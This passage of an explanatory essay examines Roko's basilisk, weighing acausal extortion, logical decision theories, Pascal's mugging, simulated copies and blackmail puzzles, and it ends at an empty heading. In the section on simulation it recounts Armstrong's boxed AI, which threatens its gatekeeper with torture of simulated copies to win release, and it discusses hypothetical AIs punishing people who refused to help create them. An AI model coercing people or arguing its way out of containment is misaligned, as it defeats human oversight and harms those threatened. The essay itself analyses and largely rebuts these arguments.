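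*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong essay, makes the most determined case that a person can predict the AI well enough. It drops Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent and considers any AI that wants to exist. Its author accepts that nobody can fully model a superintelligence, but argues that a person only needs to follow the short piece of reasoning by which it decides whether punishing people would make its existence more likely. A human can follow that reasoning, so a human and an AI might both reach the same answer. The answer yes would be self-confirming, because people who reach it have a reason to help create the AI, and the AI then has a reason to punish. The author concedes that the answer no might also be self-confirming, but thinks yes is more likely because so many people find the idea deeply disturbing, and some of them may act on it.

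The claim about the short piece of reasoning is serious, because if Alice and the AI really did carry out the same reasoning, a would be 1 and b would be 0, however little she knew about the rest of its mind. The appeal to fear is much less convincing. LessWrong's moderators have said that a new user worried about acausal extortion turns up about once a month. These people's fear is real, but it came from posts, articles and their own anxiety. Fear raises d, and if it makes people expect punishment whatever the AI will do, it raises a and b equally. The idea would be self-confirming only if people feared AIs that punish more than they feared AIs that don't.

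It is also doubtful that the frightened person and the AI follow the same reasoning. In the 2016 survey, most of those who judged Roko's argument thought it was wrong, so people who consider the same question often reach different answers. The AI could also reason further than the person did. Alice might stop at "it gains by punishing me", while the AI goes on to "but she couldn't tell whether I would, so I gain nothing". The essay considers an AI that runs through the frightening argument in a closed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. It grants that if the AI can do this and follows a logical decision theory, the human was wrong to find the argument sound. This concession undermines most of the essay's case, because Alice can't find out whether the AI can do it.

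Someone who replied to the essay suggested writing a program, at least in outline, for an agent that reasons its way into believing that an AI in the future or in another world is blackmailing it, then checking whether each step is valid. The programmer would soon have to write the step that makes the agent's picture of the blackmailer depend on what the blackmailer actually does. The programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can take this step because each has the other's code. An agent without the code would need another way to do it, and imagining a very clever AI does not create that dependence.

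### When do two processes share a decision procedure?

Applying a logical decision theory raises a harder problem than measuring a and b, because the AI needs to know what people would have concluded if its procedure had given a different answer. The theory's usual illustration is two calculators doing the same sum. A person's vague impression of an AI resembles the AI much less than one calculator resembles another, and there is no accepted account of how similar two processes must be to count as running the same procedure.

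In a 2019 critique of functional decision theory, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that it is hard to say whether even two calculators are running the same procedure. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. The two machines are calculating different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but they are doing the same sums in different notations if people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers. The foreign calculator's wiring is the same in both cases. MacAskill concluded that the physical facts don't determine which procedure a machine is running until someone decides how to interpret its inputs and outputs. If he is right, a theory that bases its advice on whether two procedures are the same also bases it on a choice of interpretation.

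A defender can answer that the theory needs dependence, not sameness. Anyone who knows the local convention can read the right sum off the foreign calculator, so its display depends on the arithmetic just as an ordinary one does. This seems right, but the defender must then say which kinds of dependence count. MacAskill also raised this problem, using a series of cases that begins with a mere statistical regularity, like the link between Nozick's gene and a tendency toward scholarship, and ends with a predictor who understands the chooser completely. In between are predictors who only partly understand what they are doing. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes in the first case and one box in the last, so its advice has to switch somewhere in between, and any particular point seems arbitrary. People who try to imagine a superintelligence are somewhere in the middle of this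 series.

The distinction can greatly change the AI's calculation. Suppose half of all possible societies are vengeful and half are forgiving. In vengeful societies, 80% of people expect their AI to punish, and 80% of the AIs do. In forgiving societies, both figures are 20%. Nothing else connects people's expectations with the AIs' conduct. Across all societies, 68% of the people whose AI punishes expect it to, compared with 32% of the people whose AI doesn't. If d is 0.5, responsiveness appears to be 18 percentage points, far more than the AI needs. But within either kind of society, people are equally likely to expect punishment whether or not their own AI will punish.

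An updateless AI that followed evidential decision theory (EDT) would count the 18 points, and might punish. An AI that followed a logical decision theory would ignore them, because a society's temper affects both the people and the AI without making either one's conclusion depend on the other's, like the pink paint on the two calculators. The same is true of much that might help people guess a future AI's character, such as sharing a culture with its builders. It is also true of the fame of Roko's story, even if an AI that had read the story were more likely to act it out.

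Logical counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if a procedure had given a different output, are another problem. If the AI's procedure leaves everyone alone, the first half of "If it had punished, Alice would have expected it" is impossible. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true whatever its second half says. "If it had punished, Alice would not have expected it" is therefore also true, so the AI can't learn from either statement how its choice relates to Alice's expectation.

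This can make an agent choose badly. Imagine an agent that has to choose between a £5 note and a £10 note, and decides by searching for proofs about what it would get from each. If it finds a proof that taking the £5 would get it £5 and taking the £10 would get it nothing, it takes the £5. The statement about the £10 is then true only because the agent never takes that note. So if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, then implies that the proof exists, and an agent that finds it before any other will take the £5. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

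One way around the problem is to treat the AI's decision as uncertain until the AI makes it, much as someone might give odds on a digit of pi she hasn't worked out. The AI could then estimate how likely people were to expect punishment given each decision it might make. But these are ordinary conditional probabilities, so they will include the misleading link from the vengeful societies unless the AI has some way to filter it out.

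This gap doesn't prove that a equals b. But without an agreed way to calculate the difference, the best available substitute is to ask where a person's beliefs about the AI came from. If she got them from a forum post, a magazine article and a television comedy, and would have come across the same things whatever the AI was going to do, its decision could have had very little influence on her beliefs. Even someone who has studied these theories closely doesn't reason as they prescribe, just as a person can understand a chess program without playing like it.

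### What changes once advanced AIs exist

All these doubts concern human predictors. Wei Dai, who first described the updateless approach, agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal trade and extortion between humans and AIs probably don't work. But he is quite worried about what happens after people have built advanced AIs, whether or not those AIs share human values, because the doubts based on human ignorance will no longer apply. Two AIs might be able to read each other's code, or know enough about how such systems develop to predict each other nearly as well without it.

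People could be drawn in indirectly. An AI acting for them might find that another AI was threatening it, and would have to decide how to respond. A person could also ask a capable AI whether a later one would punish her. If that AI predicted well, her conclusion would depend on the later AI's policy, unlike her own guess, and a − b would rise. An AI that helped to design its successor would be able to predict the successor's policy even better.

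Dai thinks fully understanding the subject requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from superintelligence. He therefore wants people to preserve and improve civilisation's ability to do philosophy. He also wants them to build AIs whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so the AIs can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them.

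## Does a small chance of a vast punishment give a reason to obey?

Nobody can prove that a future AI won't punish people for failing to help it. A person who accepts every objection so far may therefore still think she should obey, because the punishment would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs what she would lose by obeying.

Let p be the chance that people build an AI that punishes a person for not helping it, H the harm she would suffer, and k what she would lose by helping. Helping seems worthwhile whenever pH is greater than k. If p is one in a billion and H is a trillion times k, the expected harm pH is 1,000 times k. If someone persuades her that p is only one in a trillion, she can imagine a punishment a thousand times worse and get the same answer.

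A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because the person would be acting now to avoid a later harm. The AI's reasons for punishing people don't matter, since an AI that punished them by mistake would be just as dangerous to the person as one that followed a logical decision theory.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a doubter should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, who want different things. One of Yudkowsky's examples is "Professor God", who admits only atheists to heaven. He thought it was easy enough to argue that infinite rewards on both sides cancel out.

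He also devised a version with finite stakes, which is harder to dismiss. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. With three arrows instead of four, the number would already be a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Because a few symbols can express such a large number, the stranger can make the threat vastly worse without making his story much more complicated, and therefore without making it much less probable by some standard measures. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated this way might let such threats override everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

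In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal a magical reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger could and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, people who have committed to ignoring blackmail need not worry about Yudkowsky's stranger, but they still need an answer to Bostrom's mugger.

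| | Pascal's wager | Pascal's mugging | Roko's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Infinite | Finite, but as large as the mugger likes | Finite, and limited by what the AI can do |
| Source of the demand | Religious teaching | The mugger's own words | People's guesses about the AI |
| Does obeying make the threatener more likely to exist? | No | No | Yes |

An AI in this universe would have limited time and energy, so nobody can make its threat worse without limit by naming a bigger number. But such an AI is far more plausible than a mugger with magic powers. Many people expect someone to build a superintelligent AI, and Roko put his own chance of coming to harm at about 1 in 500. Some reasons for dismissing the mugger's threat therefore don't apply to the AI's.

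The last row of the table gives people a reason to refuse that Pascal didn't have. Suppose p is one in a million, and one person's help raises it by one in a trillion. Ten million other people know about the threat and don't help. By helping, she avoids an expected harm of H/1,000,000 to herself but adds H/100,000 to the total expected harm to the others. Her help therefore causes ten times as much expected harm as it prevents. Both figures are proportional to H, so a worse punishment doesn't change the comparison. This gives someone who cares only about herself no reason to refuse, but Roko was writing for altruists.

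### AIs with opposite demands

The selfish calculation has a gap as well, because an AI might punish her for helping. Let q be the chance of that, and suppose the two punishments are equally bad. Refusing exposes her to an expected harm of pH and helping to one of qH, so the expected harm she avoids by helping is:

(p − q)H

Say H is a billion times the sacrifice helping requires, and p is three in a million. If q is two in a million, helping avoids an expected harm 1,000 times that sacrifice. If q is four in a million, helping adds that much expected harm instead. A punishment a thousand times worse would make both figures a thousand times larger, but it couldn't turn a reason to refuse into a reason to help.

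We can easily imagine AIs with opposite demands. If two groups are racing to build rival AIs, the winner might punish people who helped the loser. A humane AI might punish people who gave in to the threat, to discourage others from creating an AI that tortures anyone. Even the original version of Roko's basilisk conflicts with the popular one. Someone who spends all her money on a campaign to delay advanced AI might give enough to satisfy the original, but she would defy the popular version, which demands that people help build it.

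Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make a similar reply to Bostrom's mugger. They add a stranger to Bostrom's dialogue, who suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer is no less so. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger succeeds by drawing attention to remote possibilities that favor paying, while their counterparts that favor refusing go unnoticed. Once Pascal notices these counterparts, he can pair off the possibilities and ignore both sets.

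The obvious reply is that the two chances need not be equal. Yudkowsky had already made this point about finite stakes, which cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If the punishment is a trillion times as bad as the burden of helping, p needs to exceed q by only a little over one in a trillion for the threat to give a reason to obey. The argument then depends on whether anyone has grounds for thinking that it does.

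In the mugger's case, one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that there are grounds, because the mugger has said what he will do and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan doubt this, because a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. Roko's AI hasn't said anything to anyone, so its targets don't even have a stated intention to go on.

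Any one AI has an obvious motive to punish people who didn't help it and no motive to punish those who did, but helping one AI may set back its rivals. Suppose people will build exactly one of ten equally likely AIs, and it will spare everyone who helped it. Let r be the chance that it punishes someone who helped none of the ten, and s the chance that it punishes someone who helped a rival. A person who does nothing faces a risk of r. A person who helps one of the ten is safe if people build that one and otherwise faces a risk of s, so her overall risk is 0.9s. If the AI is even 12% more likely to punish a rival's supporters than to punish bystanders, doing nothing is safer.

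An AI that punished people to make its own existence more likely might well treat a rival's supporters more harshly than bystanders, because they did more to prevent it from existing. If someone knew that one AI was 90% likely to be the one built, helping it would be safer than doing nothing, unless a rival's supporters would be punished more than ten times as severely as bystanders. But they would also need to know what that AI counts as help, and whether it would spare them for giving it.

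So the argument from a vast punishment still depends on predicting the AI. It requires less knowledge than Roko's original argument did, but it does require some reason to think that p is larger than q. A larger H makes such a reason harder to find, because the answer then depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to estimate. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if the two sides didn't balance, Pascal should perhaps take the mugger's offer. Hiller and Hasan treat ordinary dangers differently because the two sides don't balance there. Pascal is less likely to be knocked out if he steps away from the mugger, and there is no equal and opposite danger a few paces back.

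### What if the chances don't cancel?

Suppose she does have some slight reason to think p is larger than q. Should a tiny chance of a vast harm then decide what she does? Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that any chance, however small, should decide what a person does if the stake is large enough.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems absurd. Applied to punishments, their argument starts with the fact that most people would choose a certain year of punishment over a 99% chance of a thousand years. They would also choose a 99% chance of a thousand years over a 98% chance of a million. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the length of the sentence by 1,000, and the earlier option seems better every time. After 2,000 steps, the chance of punishment is about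 one in 540 million and the sentence is 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ years. Anyone who accepted every step should prefer a certain year of punishment to that remote chance. To avoid this conclusion, they must reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

She could reject a step by limiting how bad any outcome can be, which economists call a bounded utility function. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units of harm, and a sentence of n years counts as 1,000n/(n + 100). A hundred years is then 500 units, a million years is 999.9 and a trillion years is almost exactly 1,000. A one-in-a-billion risk can never count for more than a millionth of a unit, whatever the threat. But she would also exchange a certain million years of punishment for a trillion years with one chance in 5,000 of escaping punishment entirely. Even with the limit, the AI's threat may still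 give her a reason to obey. If she agrees with Roko that the danger is 1 in 500, the expected harm can be as much as two units, which might be more than the harm of helping.

She could instead treat sufficiently small chances as zero, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends. He imagines a stranger who hands you a baby and says that torturing it will prevent the suffering of a great many creatures in a distant galaxy. If the stranger names a large enough number, a calculation of expected value may favour torture. Ignoring tiny chances avoids this, but it requires a threshold, and any threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold were one in 100 million, she would prefer a chance just below it to one just above it, even if the less likely sentence were a thousand times longer. Hiller and Hasan's mugger also points out that any large chance can be divided into tiny ones. The chance that he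 will knock Pascal out in a particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, and if Pascal ignored every such chance, he would ignore the whole danger. Any sensible threshold would also be low enough that she would still have to take a 1 in 500 danger into account.

The remaining response is to accept that a tiny chance of a vast outcome can outweigh everything else. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in 2022, arguing that the alternatives have consequences even harder to believe. But if we accept it, such chances could determine even our smallest decisions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He needs no magic powers, because everyday actions really do have some minute chance of affecting the whole future of humanity.

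Accepting the result may also leave her without an answer. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) discusses the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff alternates between gains and losses as the number of tosses rises, and its size grows without limit. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding these numbers in a different order can give a different total, so the game has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes even a small chance of playing it. Rival AIs could create the same problem if their possible threats formed an endless series, each worse and less likely than the last and making the opposite demand. Physical limits on punishment might prevent this, but someone who takes every remote possibility seriously can't easily assume those limits hold. Wilkinson thinks a stronger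 version of expected value theory may be able to compare such options.

All three responses have serious drawbacks, so it is better not to rely on them to answer Roko. The objection from rival AIs doesn't need them, because it works within ordinary expected value theory. She can also allow for errors in her own reasoning. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to consider that he may be mistaken about his expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. In the AI's case, the likely mistakes are easy to identify. Fear makes one possible AI vivid and its rivals easy to forget, and a tiny error in p − q could reverse the answer.

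### Would the punishment fall on the person who refused?

If she dies before the AI exists, it can punish only a simulated copy of her. Whether that gives her a self-interested reason to obey depends on what makes somebody in the future the same person as her.

On bodily views of personal identity, a person is a particular living body or organism, so she is gone when that body dies, and a copy of her is someone else. She may still want to spare the copy from punishment, but only as she might want to spare a stranger.

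On psychological views, a person continues if her memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. A perfect copy might then be her, but an AI that could run one copy could run two. They couldn't both be her, since they would be two different people, and neither would have a better claim to be her than the other. Some defenders of psychological views say that she survives only if there is a single successor, so an AI that ran several copies would be torturing other people. The philosopher Derek Parfit's view gives the threat the most support. He thought that identity wasn't what mattered, and that a person could have the same kind of reason to care about each successor as she has to care about her own future.

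The copy would have to be a good one, though. An AI that had only a dead woman's emails and photographs would have to invent most of her memories, and it could do so in countless ways that fitted the records equally well. Many psychological views of personal identity also require the copy's memories to be caused in the right way by her experiences, and invented memories wouldn't be. Someone who had arranged to have her brain preserved would have more reason to worry, because an AI might be able to recover her memories from it.

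If she is unsure which view is correct and thinks there is a 10% chance that the copy's pain counts as hers, she can multiply H by 0.1 and repeat the original argument. But she must do the same for copies run by AIs with the opposite demand, so the sign still depends on whether p is larger than q.

### Could she already be the copy?

She might have a stronger reason to obey if she could already be a simulation. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Armstrong imagined an AI isolated in a "box". It tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will start from his situation five minutes ago, relive everything since, and be tortured only if it refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is really outside the box. If a million copies can't tell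 themselves apart from him, his chance of being the original seems to be about one in a million. Since he may already be one of the copies, he no longer needs to ask whether a copy would be him.

Elga (2004) defends this way of counting in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from a group called the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that the group has put an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that the group will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be either man, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

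The argument depends on a simpler case. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Both men wake in states that feel exactly alike. If one of them learned that he was Al, he would learn nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. Now suppose the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has still learned nothing about the coin, so he should again give heads a 10% chance. This means "heads, and I am Al" is one ninth as likely as either "tails, and I am Al" or "tails, and I am the duplicate", so the two tails possibilities are equally likely.

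Critics have called this circular, because the claim about whoever wakes seems justified only if one already thinks Al and his duplicate are equally likely. If the man who wakes can trust his memories of being Al, he can conclude from waking that the coin landed heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, adds that people who adopt principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk, where the odds are known, as in a coin toss. Dr. Evil doesn't know which man he is, and it isn't obvious that this ignorance amounts to odds of one half.

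Even if Elga is right, his principle does little to support Roko's argument. Dr. Evil is sure that his duplicate exists, whereas a person today can only guess that an AI might one day simulate her. Elga rejects as absurd the idea that she should think she is as likely as not to be a brain in a vat merely because it would feel the same. If she puts the chance that an AI simulates her at one in a million, her chance of being a simulation is no higher than that, however many copies the AI would run. Some philosophers disagree because they think we should give more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. The principle also covers only copies whose experience is indistinguishable from hers, and an AI working from old emails could produce such copies only by luck.

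Dave's case also differs in that his AI has told him what it wants, so he has good reason to think that the copies who refuse are in more danger than those who obey. A simulated person who had only read about Roko's basilisk would have to guess what the AI running her simulation wanted from her. Her help couldn't bring that AI about any sooner, because it would already exist. It might not be threatening her at all. An AI that cared about people might simulate their lives for their own sake, while one that cared only about other goals might prefer to use its resources for those.

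Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in exactly his state of mind, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have been more likely to be one of those brains than the duplicate. The Philosophy Defense Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Rival AIs could compete in the same way, and a person trying to choose the safer side would have to know which AI would run more copies of her.

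## Is it rational to refuse a threat one believes?

Suppose an AI really will punish Alice unless she helps it, and she understands it well enough that her prediction of its behavior depends on its policy. If the punishment would be worse for her than helping, then helping seems the easy choice. Yet in his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky told readers to ignore every acausal threat and accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides. He thought it obvious that agents could settle into this pattern.

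Agents who can predict that someone will accept good offers have a reason to make her offers, and agents who can predict that she will give in to threats have a reason to threaten her. She wants more offers and fewer threats, so she should accept good offers and refuse threats, provided she can tell them apart. Yudkowsky preferred to leave any worthwhile trades to a friendly AI. He added that such an AI could probably cancel out whatever people had done because of real blackmail, so that the blackmailer gained nothing.

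### When a threat is worth making

Let d now stand for what the threatener gains if the target gives in, k for the cost of making the threat and c for the cost of carrying it out. Let π be the chance that the target gives in. The threatener always pays k, gains d with probability π and loses c with probability 1 − π, so on average it gains:

πd − (1 − π)c − k

This is above zero when π(c + d) is more than c + k. Threatening therefore pays only if:

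π > (c + k)/(c + d)

If d is 100, c is 50 and k is 10, the threshold is 60/150, or 0.4. A threatener facing someone who gives in nine times out of ten gains 75 on average. If she gives in only one time in ten, it loses 45 on average and would do better not to threaten her.

Roko's AI never sends anyone a message, so its k is zero. The table shows how much difference this makes when d is 100.

| Cost of carrying out the threat (c) | Threshold if making the threat costs 10 | Threshold if making it costs nothing |
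|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |

An ordinary blackmailer has to spend effort on each victim, which is enough to protect people who seldom pay. Someone facing an acausal threat has no such protection. If the AI can punish her with almost no effort, the threat is worth making unless she is almost certain to refuse.

The argument assumes that the threatener can predict its target. If it can't tell people apart, π is the average for the whole group. In the first example, if 45% of people would give in, the threatener threatens everyone, including those who would refuse. If only 35% would give in, it threatens nobody, so those who would refuse protect those who wouldn't.

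The case for refusing also assumes that the threatener responds to incentives. An AI that liked hurting people, or that punished them because of an error in its reasoning, would still punish them even if its threats never made anyone comply. Someone who refused such an AI would be punished without having deterred it.

### Once the threat has arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. By the formula, she should start it only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts it only if she foresees that the target will pay. The target then receives a letter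 and learns that the program is running.

A target who follows causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that she can no longer undo the start of the program. She will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays, because she already knows that the letter has come, and refusing would then be much worse news than paying. The blackmailer foresees both decisions and so picks these two as victims. Either would have paid in advance for a way to bind herself to refuse.

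Someone who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced "refuse" when given the letter. The blackmailer would have predicted that output and wouldn't have started the program, so the letter would never have come. She therefore refuses, because if her procedure produced "pay" she would lose $1,000.

Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. A person who pays still loses $1,000 every time. If the mistake happens with probability 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing, even to the unlucky person who is holding the letter and knows that the prediction was wrong. At 0.11% she would lose $1,100 on average, and FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

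In general, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of suffering the harm anyway is smaller than the sacrifice demanded divided by the harm threatened. If Roko's AI threatens a punishment a billion times as bad as the sacrifice, the chance that it punishes a known refuser must be below one in a billion, and nobody could be that confident. But when odds that small matter, Alice must also count the AIs that might punish her for giving in, so she is again comparing two tiny probabilities that she can't estimate.

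A second case separates FDT from EDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then writes to tell her that it sent the letter only because exactly one of these is true: either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay.

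The follower of EDT pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means her house is sound and refusing means it is infested. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. The follower of CDT refuses, since paying $1,000 won't affect whether she has termites. The follower of FDT also refuses, but she reasons that her decision affects whether the letter comes, not whether she has termites.

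Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is termite-free, and loses an average of $10,990 in damage and payments. Someone who would refuse gets the letter only when her house has termites, and loses an average of $10,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the payer's average loss at $11,000 because it counts the $1,000 payment even when she would get no letter, but refusing still loses less.

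| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Pays | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

The predictor in the second case isn't threatening anyone, since it has no power over the termites. It gets money from the EDT follower by arranging for her to receive good news whenever she is about to pay. An acausal threatener might exploit her similarly if her giving in were merely a sign of something she wanted to be true.

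### Demands that are unfair but not threats

Refusing outright makes sense against a blackmailer, who offers no gain that the two sides could share. It is a poor rule for bargaining, where both sides lose if they can't agree and may honestly disagree about what is fair.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who follows CDT or EDT accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A responder who predictably rejected anything below $9 could get $9 from a proposer who followed CDT. But if both players can take such a stand, each wants to be the stubborn one, and they may end up with nothing.

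The article *Ultimatum Game* sets out an informal solution that Yudkowsky suggested. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair accepts any proposal that gives her at least that much. If the proposer demands $6 for himself, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. At 83%, he gets $4.98 on average, slightly less than he would have got by proposing an even split. She accepts a demand for $8 just under 62.5% of the time, and a demand for $9 just under 55.6% of the time. He therefore can't expect to gain by asking for more than $5.

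This protection costs her money, because accepting 83% of the time earns her an average of $3.32, when she could have had $4 by always accepting. Together they lose about a sixth of the money on average, but with flat refusal they would lose all of it whenever they disagreed about fairness. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which adapts the rule from Yudkowsky's fiction, adds that an unfair split could be an honest mistake, so it makes sense not to destroy everything the proposer hoped for. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky devised the rule after Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can capture all the available gains and also give the parties no incentive to lie about what they want.

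The same reasoning works for threats if one takes the threatener's fair share to be nothing. The target can give in sometimes, but too rarely for the threat to be profitable. In the first example, she could pay just under 40% of the time. That would spare her some of the harm when a threatener had misjudged her. But it is safe only if the threatener can predict no more than how likely she is to pay, because one that could foresee her decision would threaten her exactly when she was going to pay. If punishing takes almost none of the AI's resources, the largest safe probability is so close to zero that she might as well always refuse.

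### The critics' cases

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published criticisms he had first made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if people found out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, so you might get the demand even if you are someone who refuses. You are also rationally certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing, even though it ruins you, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

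A commenter defending FDT on Schwarz's essay objected that it would recommend paying the dollar if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. This is correct. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz agreed that the error rate matters, but replied that FDT would still recommend ruin over paying a dollar if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

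MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, removes the blackmailer and makes the loss worse. You face two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she foresaw that you would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. She left a note to say she had predicted you would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

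CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends going left and taking the bomb. If your procedure produced "left", the simulation would have produced it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb, so a policy of going left saves $100 nearly every time. That saving outweighs the tiny chance of burning to death unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tightens the case further by having the predictor ask what you would do if you saw a bomb on the left.

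MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring you, you should choose the option that is best for you. Someone who can see the bomb can therefore tell which box to take without a theory of probability. If she isn't quite certain, he says, a principle that covered near-certainty would give the same answer.

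In another of Schwarz's cases, a person benefits from the policy through somebody else's choice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in his place remains childless and happy. The commenter who defended FDT objected that the father's existence hadn't depended on his choice in this way, so father and son couldn't have faced the same problem. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son had reason to believe they did.

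### Judging a policy by all the cases it governs

Defenders of FDT answer that the critics look only at the one case in which the policy turns out badly. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disputes MacAskill's charge that the theory's advice about the bomb is bizarre. Suppose that a million people each have a secret like the one in Schwarz's case, and that the blackmailer wrongly targets one refuser in ten million. If everyone would pay, each person loses $1, for a total of $1,000,000. If everyone would refuse, the chance that anyone gets blackmailed is only about one in ten, and the group loses $100,000 on average. Anyone choosing for the whole group, or for herself before she knew whether she would be blackmailed, would choose to refuse.

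Payers would probably lose even more than this. A blackmailer who can predict that someone would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000 can also predict that she would pay $900,000, and has little reason to ask for less. The demand in mechanical blackmail is fixed, so a policy of paying looks cheaper than it would be against a greedy blackmailer. Schwarz's example is even stranger, because the blackmailer demands only a dollar from someone he could ruin.

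The woman who gets the demand still bears the whole loss, and the money that other refusers save does her no good. Critics can accept that refusers do better on average and still deny that refusing is the right act for her. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures, though the answer determines which theory does best. Schwarz similarly argues that among people already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT do much better, and that those who follow FDT do better only if one also counts how rarely they face it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

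The dispute matters less for Roko's threat than for these examples, because nobody alive today is in the position of the woman with the letter or of someone who can already see the bomb. Alice may still be able to avoid being threatened, since the AI does not exist yet and its policy may depend on how people like her behave. Even a follower of CDT can see some reason to refuse, because an AI would need evidence to estimate π, and the record of how people responded to the idea is an obvious source. One person's effect on that record is tiny, but her effect on whether the AI gets built is also tiny, and Roko's argument needs that effect to count.

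### Has anyone proved that refusal works?

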